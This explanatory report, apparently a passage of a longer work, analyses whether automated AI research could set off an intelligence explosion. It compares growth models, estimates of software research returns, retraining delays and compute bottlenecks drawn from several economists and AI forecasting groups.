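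When several things accumulate at once, the test uses a table of elasticities that records how strongly each one speeds up the growth of each of the others. The table's dominant eigenvalue measures how strongly the whole system reinforces its own growth, and growth accelerates if this eigenvalue is above 1. Under some simplifying assumptions, the test is again whether a sum exceeds 1. A core loop of 0.8 falls short alone, but the total reaches 1.05 if the loop through training chips and data adds 0.15 and the loop through chips for research adds 0.1.

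Output here can mean a country's GDP or one company's revenue. The company-level loop is already running, since a developer with a better model earns more and can buy more chips. The economy-wide loop is slower, which is partly why Cunningham and colleagues leave it out of their numerical estimate. Including it would also require five more elasticities, and there is little direct evidence on how much AI capability raises GDP.

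Chan and colleagues use the same theory to argue that if AI automates both software and hardware research fast enough, output and AI research labor could in principle go to infinity in finite time, even though some tasks are hard to automate. A software loop too weak to accelerate alone could therefore still be part of a larger loop that accelerates. But new chips take years to make, so this matters more for the years after the threshold than for the first few months.

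### How long one turn of the loop takes

The growth equation assumes that each improvement immediately helps to find the next one. In practice, a company has to design, train and deploy a system before that system can do research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls the time for one cycle of self-improvement the generation time. Its main result is that a vertical asymptote requires this time to shrink towards zero fast enough.

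If chips get no harder to improve, Yudkowsky's engineers, who run on the chips they design, finish each turn in half the time of the one before, and infinitely many turns fit into 36 months. If the turns instead take 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months, with the nth taking 12/n months, they also shrink towards zero, but their total length has no upper limit. A hundred turns take just over five years, and a thousand take seven and a half. At any date the company has completed only finitely many turns, each with a finite gain, so A is still finite.

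Ord proves that growth reaches a vertical asymptote if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains in A add up without limit. Easily meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. If the nth generation takes 1/n as long as the first, there is no asymptote even if every generation multiplies A by 2^A. If the times shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, there is an asymptote even if the nth generation adds only 1/n to A.

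A's doubling time can keep shrinking without A reaching infinity by any date. This happens, for example, if every turn of the loop takes three months and each proportional gain is larger than the last. Ord calls growth super-exponential when its rate keeps rising, and he thinks a strong loop normally produces it. He thinks asymptotes are much less likely, because it seems highly unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero.

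### Retraining as the slowest turn

The most important delay is probably the training run for a new model, which can take three months or more. To see how this affects the forecast, suppose the three companies now work in three-month rounds. Each company's AI researchers stay the same during a round, and their improvements go into a new model that takes over when the round ends. At the start, all three companies find improvements at a pace that would double A in three months if the researchers never got better.

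| r | Ten doublings if improvements feed back at once | Ten doublings in three-month rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 45 months | 54 months |
| 1.0 | 21 months | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 11 months | 21 months |

Retraining adds about nine months in each case, which almost doubles the fastest company's time. With instant feedback, that company's A would become infinite after 15 months. With retraining in rounds, A has reached 76 times its starting level by then. Retraining also narrows the gap between companies, so the slowest takes about 2.6 times as long as the fastest instead of four times. A forecaster who expects long training runs should therefore lower the top of the speed range more than the bottom.

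The fastest company still accelerates, doubling A in its first round and quadrupling it in its seventh. Chan and colleagues make the related point that long runs could limit the rate of progress even if the gap between successive generations keeps growing.

A company might also shorten its training runs. Eth and Davidson note that better algorithms have historically made both training and experiments more efficient, and they think these gains could speed up each successive run. But when training efficiency doubles, a company can train an equally capable model in half the time or a more capable one in the same time. The more it shortens its runs, the less it gains in capability, which was supposed to make the next round more productive.

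Runs also can't shorten forever. Suppose each turn of the loop raises A by 10%, and a company cuts the time per turn from twelve weeks to one but can go no lower. Turns then happen 12 times as often, a speed-up of 12, and A grows about 142-fold a year instead of about 1.5-fold. After that the growth rate stays constant. Ord thinks such a floor is plausible. He expects exponential growth at human speed, then acceleration as generation times fall, then a faster exponential at machine speed, and finally a slowdown as A approaches some upper limit. That limit could come from the chips, the type of algorithm, the training data or weaknesses in the AI that started the process.

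A company can also avoid retraining by improving the same model through further training after the main run, or by changing the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and organises its work. Redesigning a scaffold can take seconds, whereas better methods for the main training run take months and new chip-making machines take decades. But Ord argues that the shortest loops cover only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. An agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold would improve for a while and then run out of gains, because the model inside stays the same. The loops that avoid the retraining delay are therefore the most likely to produce growth spurts.

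Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training runs would hold back progress, or on how much workarounds could help.

### Where Ord and the economists part

Ord mainly disagrees with the economists' models about whether to treat feedback as instant. For some loops this makes little difference. When a microphone is 30 metres from its own loudspeaker, the sound gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, and a smooth curve describes it well enough. With retraining, each step lasts months and A may double in a single one, so the smooth curve is badly wrong, as it was for the fastest company. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that they treat some variables as continuous when they really grow in small steps. Their approximation works if most of the gains come from quick changes to existing models, and much less well if they come from new training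 runs.

Ord also questions the shape of the curve. Jones's equation makes the growth rate depend on a fixed power of A, so any acceleration leads to an asymptote. Ord gives a counterexample in which dA/dt is A × log(A). This could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one is slightly more productive when there are more colleagues to learn from. Growth is then faster than any exponential, but A does not reach infinity in finite time. Cunningham and colleagues assume less than Jones because they allow elasticities to change over time. They use the simple case of constant elasticities mostly to get numbers.

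The models also require a choice of what A stands for. Economists usually choose efficiency, because it has natural units. Ord says this models an explosion in labor rather than in intelligence, and so perhaps gives a lower bound on what might happen, since an AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. But intelligence has no agreed scale, and whether a company's progress counts as accelerating can depend on the scale chosen. Chess programs, for example, improve steadily in rating points, but the same progress looks exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

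Some measures can reach infinity without any dramatic change. For example, the average time between an AI's mistakes becomes infinite when its reliability reaches 100%. Ord thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat like this. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's suite, but the system might still be bad at learning from a few examples or having original ideas.

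These differences affect what a developer could learn from its own measurements. Cunningham and colleagues say that estimating the strength of the loop, tracking it and extrapolating to when it might pass 1 is "arguably the most important empirical exercise" on the subject. Ord replies, in effect, that no such measurement can confirm or rule out an asymptote without assuming the shape of the curve, because stronger growth later can make up for weak growth earlier. Suppose a developer sees growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. The growth rate is rising, but if it kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, there would be no asymptote.

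Both can be right, because growth can accelerate without reaching an asymptote. A loop strength above 1 means that the growth rate is rising now, which is what a forecaster needs to know for the first months after the threshold. Ord accepts loop strength as limited evidence, and would also consider how it has been changing and how far generation times can fall. He doesn't see the difficulty of reaching an asymptote as a reason to relax, because an AI that merely followed the human path of progress ten times as fast would produce a decade of advances every year. He suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report their current generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

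## Estimates of research returns from past software progress

The growth models require a value for r, which researchers can only estimate from past data. They pick a period and divide the number of times efficiency doubled by the number of times research input doubled. If efficiency doubled three times while research input doubled twice, r is 1.5.

Dividing the growth rate of software efficiency (A) by that of research input (E) gives r exactly only when growth is steady. In Jones's equation, the growth rate of A stays constant only if E^λ and A^β rise at the same pace, and the ratio of the two growth rates then equals λ/β, which is r. Suppose efficiency and research input are both tripling each year, but the growth rate of efficiency is also rising by 20% a year. The division gives 1, while the true r is about 1.17 if β is 1 and 1.33 if β is 0.5, and nobody has a good measurement of β.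 Cunningham and colleagues, who set out this algebra, think past software progress was smooth enough for the division to be reasonable, but they don't expect it to hold once AI is speeding up the research.

Eth and Davidson measure research input as all the work done so far, while Cunningham and colleagues measure it as the work done per year. The two measures grow at the same rate as long as input grows exponentially. They would diverge if AI suddenly multiplied the workforce, because yearly work would jump immediately while the cumulative total would rise gradually.

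### Chess engines and other software

Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has the best record. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (Epoch AI, 2024) uses it to estimate r. Whenever Stockfish's developers adopt a change, they estimate how many rating points it adds. Epoch converted those points into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain, which gave a series for A over time. It measured research input by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. The resulting estimate of r was 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.54 to 1.12.

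For four other kinds of software, Epoch had only an average rate of progress over several years and a count of researchers who published relevant work. It started with a wide range of plausible values for r and updated on that one data point, so it could not test whether the model fits. The table combines Epoch's measures with the central estimates as Eth and Davidson report them.

| Software | What efficiency means here | Research input | Central estimate of r |
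|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | computing time saved for the same playing strength | tests run | 0.83 |
| Linear programming (optimising under constraints) | running efficiency | authors | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | computing power needed for training | authors | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | practice data needed for training | authors | 1.6 |
| SAT solvers (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | running efficiency | authors | 3.5 |

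None of these estimates is statistically significantly different from 1. The 90% range for computer vision, for example, is 0.8 to 2.4. The threshold of 1 also applies exactly only to running efficiency, because improving it lets the same chips run more AI researchers. The vision and reinforcement learning figures measure something else.

All five estimates are still far above the figure for the economy as a whole, so the returns to software research seem unusually high. Epoch quotes an r of about 0.32 for the United States from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom and colleagues, 2020), and got 0.25 when it repeated the analysis.

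Epoch AI puts the most weight on chess because the data are best. Eth and Davidson put more on computer vision because it is closer to today's AI, and they add that Epoch's preliminary analysis of language models gave an r at least as high. Both choices are defensible, but the starting value of r is just below 1 with chess and well above 1 with computer vision. Epoch did not think its results were strong evidence that software alone could drive an explosion. Hardware and software had improved at similar speeds, and it suspected that better hardware had let researchers try ideas they couldn't have tried before.

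### Adjusting the vision estimate

Eth and Davidson adjusted the 1.4 estimate both up and down. Training efficiency leaves out gains that developers make after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, better scaffolds and methods for generating text faster. These multiply with the gains in training, and Eth and Davidson thought they might raise r by up to a factor of two. They allowed up to another factor of two for new abilities, because most of AI's recent usefulness came from doing new things rather than from doing old things more cheaply. Their resulting best guess for r was about 1 to 4.

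Eth and Davidson then considered a fixed stock of chips. In the past, researchers had more chips each year, so they could run more experiments and design algorithms for scales at which no one had worked before, where easy improvements remained. Because a fixed stock removes both advantages, Eth and Davidson cut their guess to about 0.5 to 2.

Each of these adjustments is a judgment, and each is about large enough to change the forecast from a loop that fades to one that runs away. From the same starting figure, applying only the cut for fixed chips gives 0.7, while applying all three adjustments at full strength gives 2.8. Eth and Davidson say their uncertainty is high. They also offer a cross-check, which they ask readers to treat with particular caution. Algorithms of all kinds improved by a median of 28% a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science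 graduates grew by around 7% a year, which implies an r of about 4.

### How fast software has improved

Published rates for language models differ by far more than those two views do. Ho and co-authors' 2024 estimate of a threefold gain each year covers pretraining, the main run in which a model learns to predict text. Their 95% interval for the doubling time was 5 to 14 months, or a gain of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite two figures for all software combined, 3.5-fold a year from 2025 and tenfold a year from 2026.

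Some higher numbers measure prices, which also depend on chips and profit margins. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports two Epoch researchers' estimate that the lowest price for a fixed level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year. The price of a new capability fell by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter after two years, and the researchers suggest that it carries a scarcity premium until competitors catch up. Treating the 13-fold figure as a measure of software efficiency would therefore overstate r.

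Research input is also hard to measure. Most estimates use headcount, which Cunningham and colleagues cite as growing two to three times a year at the leading companies, but a company's staff includes people who do no research. The next table divides the published rates of software progress by the low and high ends of that headcount range.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r if research input doubles each year | r if research input triples each year |
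|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small runs) | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, frontier runs) | 1.3 | 0.83 |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (all software) | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (all software) | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Estimates of research returns that look close can fall on opposite sides of 1. If software improved 2.5-fold, for instance, the estimate is above 1 if the research staff doubled over the same period and below 1 if it tripled.

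Researchers also use chips for experiments, so a better measure of input would average the growth of staff and chips, weighted by what the company spends on each. These weights are valid if companies spend well, because a company that got more from an extra dollar of chips than from an extra dollar of salary would buy more chips. Suppose salaries are a third of the spending, which is close to one published estimate, and chips grow 3.3-fold a year. If headcount doubles and efficiency triples in the same year, r is 1.07. If headcount also triples, r is 0.95.

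Even the choice of measure within one field can have this effect. Eth and Davidson report OpenAI's finding that the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed level of performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, which means efficiency doubled about every 16 months. Epoch found that it doubled every nine months from 2012 to 2022, and the vision estimate of 1.4 uses Epoch's rate. With OpenAI's slower rate and the same growth in researchers, the estimate would be about 0.8.

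### Progress that depends on scale

The first two rows of the table, which show faster progress for large runs, come from Gundlach and co-authors (2025). The gap between the two rows is a problem for the usual way of measuring A, which assumes that capability is A multiplied by training computing power. Cunningham and colleagues accept that Gundlach's evidence shows this formula is wrong.

They illustrate the problem with a deliberately extreme alternative. Let T be training computing power, and let capability be T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. With 100 units of T and an A of 50, capability is 5,000. If researchers double A to 100, capability doubles to 10,000. If they double A again, capability stays at 10,000 until T increases, because a run of 100 units is too small to make use of the better algorithm.

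Suppose that A and T have both doubled every year and that A has never been larger than T. Dividing capability by T would show software efficiency doubling every year and would give a high r. If the company then had to stop buying chips, software gains would stop as soon as A caught up with T, however many AI researchers it had. The historical r, though accurate for the past, would be useless for predicting this.

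Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to doubt this explanation. Researchers may have found algorithms for large runs because their employers kept building larger runs. Researchers short of chips have no reason to look for a method that needs more of them, and couldn't test it anyway. An AI system that had to improve itself on a fixed number of chips might concentrate on getting more out of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. On that view, the 1.5-fold rate for small runs is low partly because few people were trying to raise it. Nobody has run the experiment that would distinguish the two explanations, in which a company with frontier-level staff would keep its number of chips fixed for years.

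### Fifteen per cent against nine

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues combined the available figures to test whether AI progress is already sustaining its own acceleration. They used the version of their condition in which three quantities have to multiply to more than 1: r, the response of research effort to AI capability, and the response of capability to software efficiency. They had rough values for the first and third, so they calculated how large the second would have to be.

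They set r at 1, the table's value for when efficiency and input both triple each year. The tripling of input comes from estimates of headcount and of the world's stock of AI chips. They left out the chips that companies use to run AI researchers, because nobody has published what companies spend on them. That spending is rising quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by its internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Including this spending would make research input grow faster, which would lower r unless efficiency growth had also sped up.

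For the third number, they fitted a line to Epoch's data on many models, relating each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to the computing power used to train it. Each doubling of computing power was associated with about 4.5 more points, which corresponds to an elasticity of 6.5 in their units. To apply this to software, they assumed that doubling software efficiency helps as much as doubling computing power. Gundlach's results cast doubt on that assumption. Good estimates of training computing power are also scarce for models since 2024.

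Together these figures imply a break-even point of about 15% more research effort per ECI point. Doubling software efficiency adds 4.5 ECI points, which at 15% per point, compounded, roughly doubles research effort. With an r of 1, doubling research effort doubles efficiency again. If each point raises research effort by less than about 15%, each round of improvement is smaller than the last.

To estimate the actual gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey in Anthropic's documentation for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, the company's staff estimated that using Claude gave them about a fourfold gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, below the break-even. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI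 is not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration, though it could be before long.

The survey figure is the weakest part. It is self-reported, its authors call it very likely an overestimate, and it concerns a different model from the one that supplied the 16 points. It also measures how much more staff get done, which is larger than the gain in research effort. If staff are a third of research input and chips are the rest, staff who get four times as much done raise research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% for each of the 16 points. The size of that correction depends on how easily labor can substitute for chips. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), found that labor substitutes easily in their baseline model but poorly in a model where experiments must be close to the size of the largest training runs.

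At 3%, the loop would have to be about five times stronger to sustain itself. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam similarly says it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger, but adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

Other changes to the inputs reverse the conclusion. If software progress is tenfold a year and input still triples, r is 2.1 and the break-even drops to about 7%, below the 9% gain per point. The 9% is also an average over 16 points. If the first eight points had raised output only 1.17-fold and the last eight 3.4-fold, the total would still be fourfold, but the newest models would already be at break-even. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, noting that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

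The test is most useful as a list of what a developer would need to record. Its results suggest that the loop is currently too weak to sustain itself, but choosing a different software growth rate can erase the margin.

### Weak data and a borrowed model

Counting authors or papers in one field misses ideas that come from other fields. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses residual connections, which let information skip past layers of the network. These came largely from computer vision, so a count of language researchers leaves out the people who developed them. Counting only a company's own staff leaves out the academic research it builds on. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies have, so a complete count would show slower growth in input and a higher r. If the complete input only doubled each year and efficiency tripled, r would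 be 1.6 instead of 1.0.

Other errors push estimates of r down. The calculations usually treat software progress as constant because they have only a single average rate, but the pace may have changed when reasoning models arrived. An average also gives only the ratio of λ to β, so even a perfect estimate of r would not determine the timing.

The model comes from the study of whole economies, and its users treat having more AI researchers as interchangeable with having better ones. If greater intelligence helps research more than greater numbers do, the usual estimates of r are too low. If intelligence rises more slowly than efficiency, they could be too high.

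Eth and Davidson argue that each doubling of total research brings a similar number of doublings in performance. Solar panels and transistors followed that pattern for decades, with cumulative production in place of research. Eth and Davidson concede that most of this evidence is indirect, and that if their conclusions are wrong, this relationship is one of the likelier reasons.

### Whether ideas in AI are getting harder to find

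The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas argued in 2026 that returns in AI are already falling, a case Noah Smith summarises on his blog Noahpinion. They accept that AI progress has sped up, but find that each unit of progress has cost more in research spending than the one before. They also estimated an economic model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

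In almost any field, one would expect further progress to take more and more research effort, but r can still be far above 1, as it was for computer chips. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up the regular doubling of chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. An 18-fold increase is only a little over four doublings of research input, and density doubled about 20 times over the same decades, so r was about 5. Davidson's estimates for computing hardware, which Eth and Davidson quote, were about 7 over the long run and about 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, though they might be somewhat too high.

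If ideas get harder to find, β is above zero, but the loop fades only if each doubling of software efficiency takes more than twice as much research as the one before. Garicano and Imas's finding lowers the odds of an explosion, but the rising cost alone doesn't show whether AI meets that condition. Spending is also an awkward measure of research. Cunningham and colleagues point out that one would first have to correct it for price changes, and that no ready-made price index fits AI research, where computing gets cheaper quickly and salaries do not.

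Smith also presents two opposing arguments about Anthropic's recent acceleration. METR's study of the company attributed most of it, perhaps 80%, to AI, and METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power had not caused it. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, sceptics replied that Anthropic's gains seem to come from spending on computing power that is growing even faster. If the sceptics are right, Anthropic could be moving faster with no improvement in its returns. A company whose efficiency and research input both go from tripling each year to growing ninefold still has an r of 1.

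The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues the other side. He says AI systems became extremely good at mathematics within a few years because they are persistent and can connect ideas from neighboring fields, and that AI research also has answers a machine can check. He expects algorithms to improve radically faster once AI is as good at AI research as the best people. This is a good reason to expect research effort to jump, but it is less relevant to r, because persistent AI researchers would first use up the easy discoveries that people happened to miss. Smith thinks the dispute depends on whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, and that we will have to wait to find out.

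### From human researchers to AI researchers

Every estimate of r is based on research that people directed. To apply these estimates to the months after the threshold, forecasters must assume that doubling the AI research effort produces as much progress as doubling the human effort did. Cunningham and colleagues make this assumption explicitly. They combine people, chips and AI researchers into one quantity of research effort and use the past growth of the human part to predict what the AI part will do.

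The assumption that AI researchers will have the same λ and β as people is more plausible for β than for λ. β reflects how much harder the next improvement is to find, which depends a good deal on the problem, and the AI researchers will start from the software that people left them. λ reflects how much researchers duplicate one another's work, which depends on who they are. Thousands of copies of one model may have the same idea at the same time, or they may coordinate better than any human team because they can share everything they learn. If people had a λ and a β of 1, and AI researchers had a λ of 0.75, r would fall from 1 to 0.75. If their λ were 1.25, r would rise to 1.25. Developers can't determine which to expect from records of human research.

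Some evidence suggests that β doesn't carry over unchanged either. In METR's test on training a small language model, human contributors had cost roughly $2,500 per 1% gain in speed. AI agents found their first gains cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, much sooner than people's did. People could still find improvements beyond the point where the agents' progress levelled off.

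Better agents will make more progress, and agents better than the best human teams might find improvements that people never would. The record of human research is therefore most informative about the first few doublings after the threshold, when the AI researchers are still close in ability to the people they replaced. Even for those doublings, it is consistent with values of r from about 0.5 to 2.

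## Whether AI researchers would be held back by a shortage of computing power

The estimates of r come from years when companies bought more chips as they hired more people. After the threshold, a company could add the equivalent of thousands of researchers within weeks while its stock of chips barely changed. Researchers have to test most ideas in AI by training a model, which uses chips. If chips are short, the extra researchers will spend much of their time waiting for them.

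AI researchers could make better use of the chips they have, but sceptics argue that this gain runs out. Once the company wastes no computing power, ideas still get harder to find and each one takes more experiments than the last, so progress on a fixed stock of chips slows down.

### How well labor can replace chips

The dispute is over the value of σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power for experiments, which measures how readily a company swaps one for the other when their relative prices change. If computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers and the company responds by using 2% more of it per researcher, σ is 2. If the company keeps the same mix whatever the prices, σ is 0, and research needs labor and computing power in fixed proportions, as a haulage firm needs one driver per lorry.

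The standard formula assumes that σ is the same at every mix of the two. With equal weight on each, it is:

research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

K is experimental compute and L is research labor. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L. The table shows the factor by which research effort rises when L grows and K stays the same.

| σ | Labor × 2 | Labor × 10 | Labor × 1,000 | Most that labor alone can achieve |
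|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power is below 1, adding labor while computing power stays fixed can raise research output only up to a ceiling. At an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling is so low that increasing labor a thousandfold raises output little more than increasing it tenfold.

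If the elasticity of substitution between labor and computing power is 1, adding labor can speed up research without limit, but each further gain takes a great deal of it. Kwa quotes a rule of this kind from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed-up is roughly labor to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. With a fixed supply of chips, a twofold speed-up takes 3.5 times as much labor, and a tenfold speed-up takes 66 times as much. If the elasticity is above 1, progress can eventually depend almost entirely on labor.

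In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu worked out when software efficiency would explode with a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, an explosion only requires r to be above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labor's exponent has to be above 1, so with Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, r would have to exceed 1.8. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires improvements to get easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without any AI.

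A σ just below 1 still allows a very large speed-up. In the table's second row, an explosion in the strict sense is impossible, but a company with a thousand times as much labor does ten times as much research each year.

### Two answers from the same budgets

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ, using 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. They assumed that every company bought the cheapest mix of staff and chips for the research it wanted done. They then estimated σ as the percentage by which a company's research compute per employee rises when the cost of an employee, relative to a unit of computing power, rises by 1%.

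The estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. If that estimate is right, AI researchers could largely make up for a lack of chips.

Whitfill and Wu then changed their measure of the research input from raw computing power to the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, because a useful experiment may have to grow as models grow. They calculated this number by dividing a company's research compute by the compute it uses for training. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labor can't replace experiments at all.

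The same accounts can support both answers, as a hypothetical company shows. Its salaries stay level, the price of computing power halves, and both its largest training run and its research compute per employee grow fourfold. If research compute is measured in raw computing power, its price halved and its use per employee quadrupled, so σ is 2. If it is measured in experiments the size of the largest run, each experiment costs twice as much and the company still runs the same number per employee, so σ is 0.

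Whitfill and Wu don't say which version is right. The raw version uses better data, but they point out that if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer, yet doing so changed it completely.

The data behind the second version are also weak. The researchers had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments per company constant by assumption, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's reported costs for that year were $3 billion for "compute to train models" and $1 billion for "research compute amortization", and it isn't clear what the split means. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed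 the same every year, because the method relies on changes, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

The first estimate is also less firm than it looks. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power in a different way, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as similar, but a value below 1 brings back the ceiling. With equal weights, though, the ceiling would be more than 300 times the starting effort, so it would hardly matter in the first months. Cunningham and colleagues call the whole attempt inconclusive.

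### Reasons to expect a binding limit

Epoch AI found that hardware and software improved at similar speeds, as one would expect if software progress depended on better hardware. But a growing budget pays for both researchers and chips, so software and hardware would improve together even if neither depended on the other.

Epoch researchers pointed to a study of American manufacturing that estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital, at 0.7. They argued that a similar value in AI would stop a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note that follows up Eth and Davidson's report, treats this as the strongest version of the argument and tries to rebut it. It calculates that economic estimates of σ, which range from about 0.45 to 0.87, would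 cap progress at between 2 and 100 times today's speed.

Forethought objects that such studies cover cases in which the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, whereas AI could multiply research labor by many thousands. Estimates over longer periods are also closer to 1. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms can't use a sudden influx of workers well at first, but later invent ways of working that make better use of them. Forethought thinks AI researchers might manage that reorganisation in days or weeks. That seems optimistic, since the company would have to test its new methods on the same chips.

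*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on research and development compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs for the models they released.

| Company and period | Spending on R&D compute | Share that went to final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
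| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Companies spent three to nine times as much on other work as on the final training runs. This work included experiments of various sizes, generating training data, basic research and models they never released. They would be unlikely to spend that much on it if they could work out the right design by thought alone.

However, the shares can't show how the value of experiments would change if labor became abundant. They also measure money, not calculations. Denain and Wu note that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. A large staff of AI engineers could reduce much of that waste.

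Their comparison is also a small test of whether knowledge can replace experiments. A company that follows the leaders can learn what works from them, so it should need fewer experiments of its own and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction and Z.ai doesn't. Denain and Wu draw no conclusion because the comparison covers only three companies and the margins of error are wide.

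### Ways around the limit

AI researchers could run smaller experiments. If a result at a thousandth of full size carried over reliably to the full-size model, the same chips would provide a thousand times as many useful tests. Whitfill and Wu include this factor in their model but treat it as fixed, which assumes that AI systems are no better than people at predicting large runs from small ones. That assumption is doubtful for a system past the threshold. However, Gundlach and co-authors found slower software progress in small runs, which suggests that many methods may work only at large scale.

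Automated researchers could also choose experiments better, design them to answer several questions at once and stop them as soon as the result is clear. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one, and the median guess was six times. Economic estimates of σ can't capture this, because they count workers but don't measure their ability. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that people in the field think better judgment gets more out of the same chips.

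When training methods become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Doubling A then doubles both the AI workforce and the number of experiments, so chips no longer limit the loop, and the condition for acceleration is again that r is above 1, whatever the value of σ.

One argument that computing power would hold researchers back is that research needs experiments close to the frontier, and greater efficiency doesn't allow more of those. Suppose a company uses 100 units of computing power for its largest run and 900 for research, which is enough for nine full-size experiments. If efficiency doubles, the largest run produces a better model and each experiment has to match it, so the company can still run only nine. It could run more by keeping its models at one level of capability and reducing the computing power they need, but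 it would then get more AI researchers, not better ones.

Forethought answers that if near-frontier experiments were the limit, software progress should already have slowed, because training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of four- to fivefold a year for training runs and 3.3-fold for chips. At those rates, the number of full-size runs the world's chips could support would fall by between a sixth and a third each year. This argument counts heavily against a σ near zero but less against 0.7, because companies were hiring quickly during the same years and the extra staff could have made up part of the loss.

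In principle, labor could entirely replace the chips used for experiments, because enough AI researchers could simulate an experiment by doing the neural network's arithmetic in their heads. Forethought offers this only as a toy example and says it wouldn't be feasible. AI researchers also run on chips, so the simulation would use far more computing power than the experiment it replaced.

The CES formula treats research as a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Forethought suggests instead that AI can improve by several separate routes, including better scaffolds, better data and small experiments, and that progress needs only one of them to avoid the chip limit. However, the routes that use the fewest chips may also stop producing gains soonest, as Ord argues of scaffolds.

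Forethought's remaining argument is that the low ceilings are implausible, because unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers should be able to speed up software progress at least tenfold. Based on conversations with AI researchers about what they would do with abundant labor, it concludes that σ is most likely between about 0.83 and 1, though it accepts that a sceptic could reasonably settle for a low ceiling. Forethought estimates a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year.

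### What a developer's own budget can reveal

A developer has better figures than Whitfill and Wu had, because it knows what it spends on researchers, on experiments and on running AI systems that do research. If it spends well, it can infer how much each input matters from that input's share of the budget. For example, if two-thirds of the budget goes to experiments, 1% more experimental compute raises research effort by about 0.67%. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even if the company spends badly, the shares still reflect what its managers believe each input is worth.

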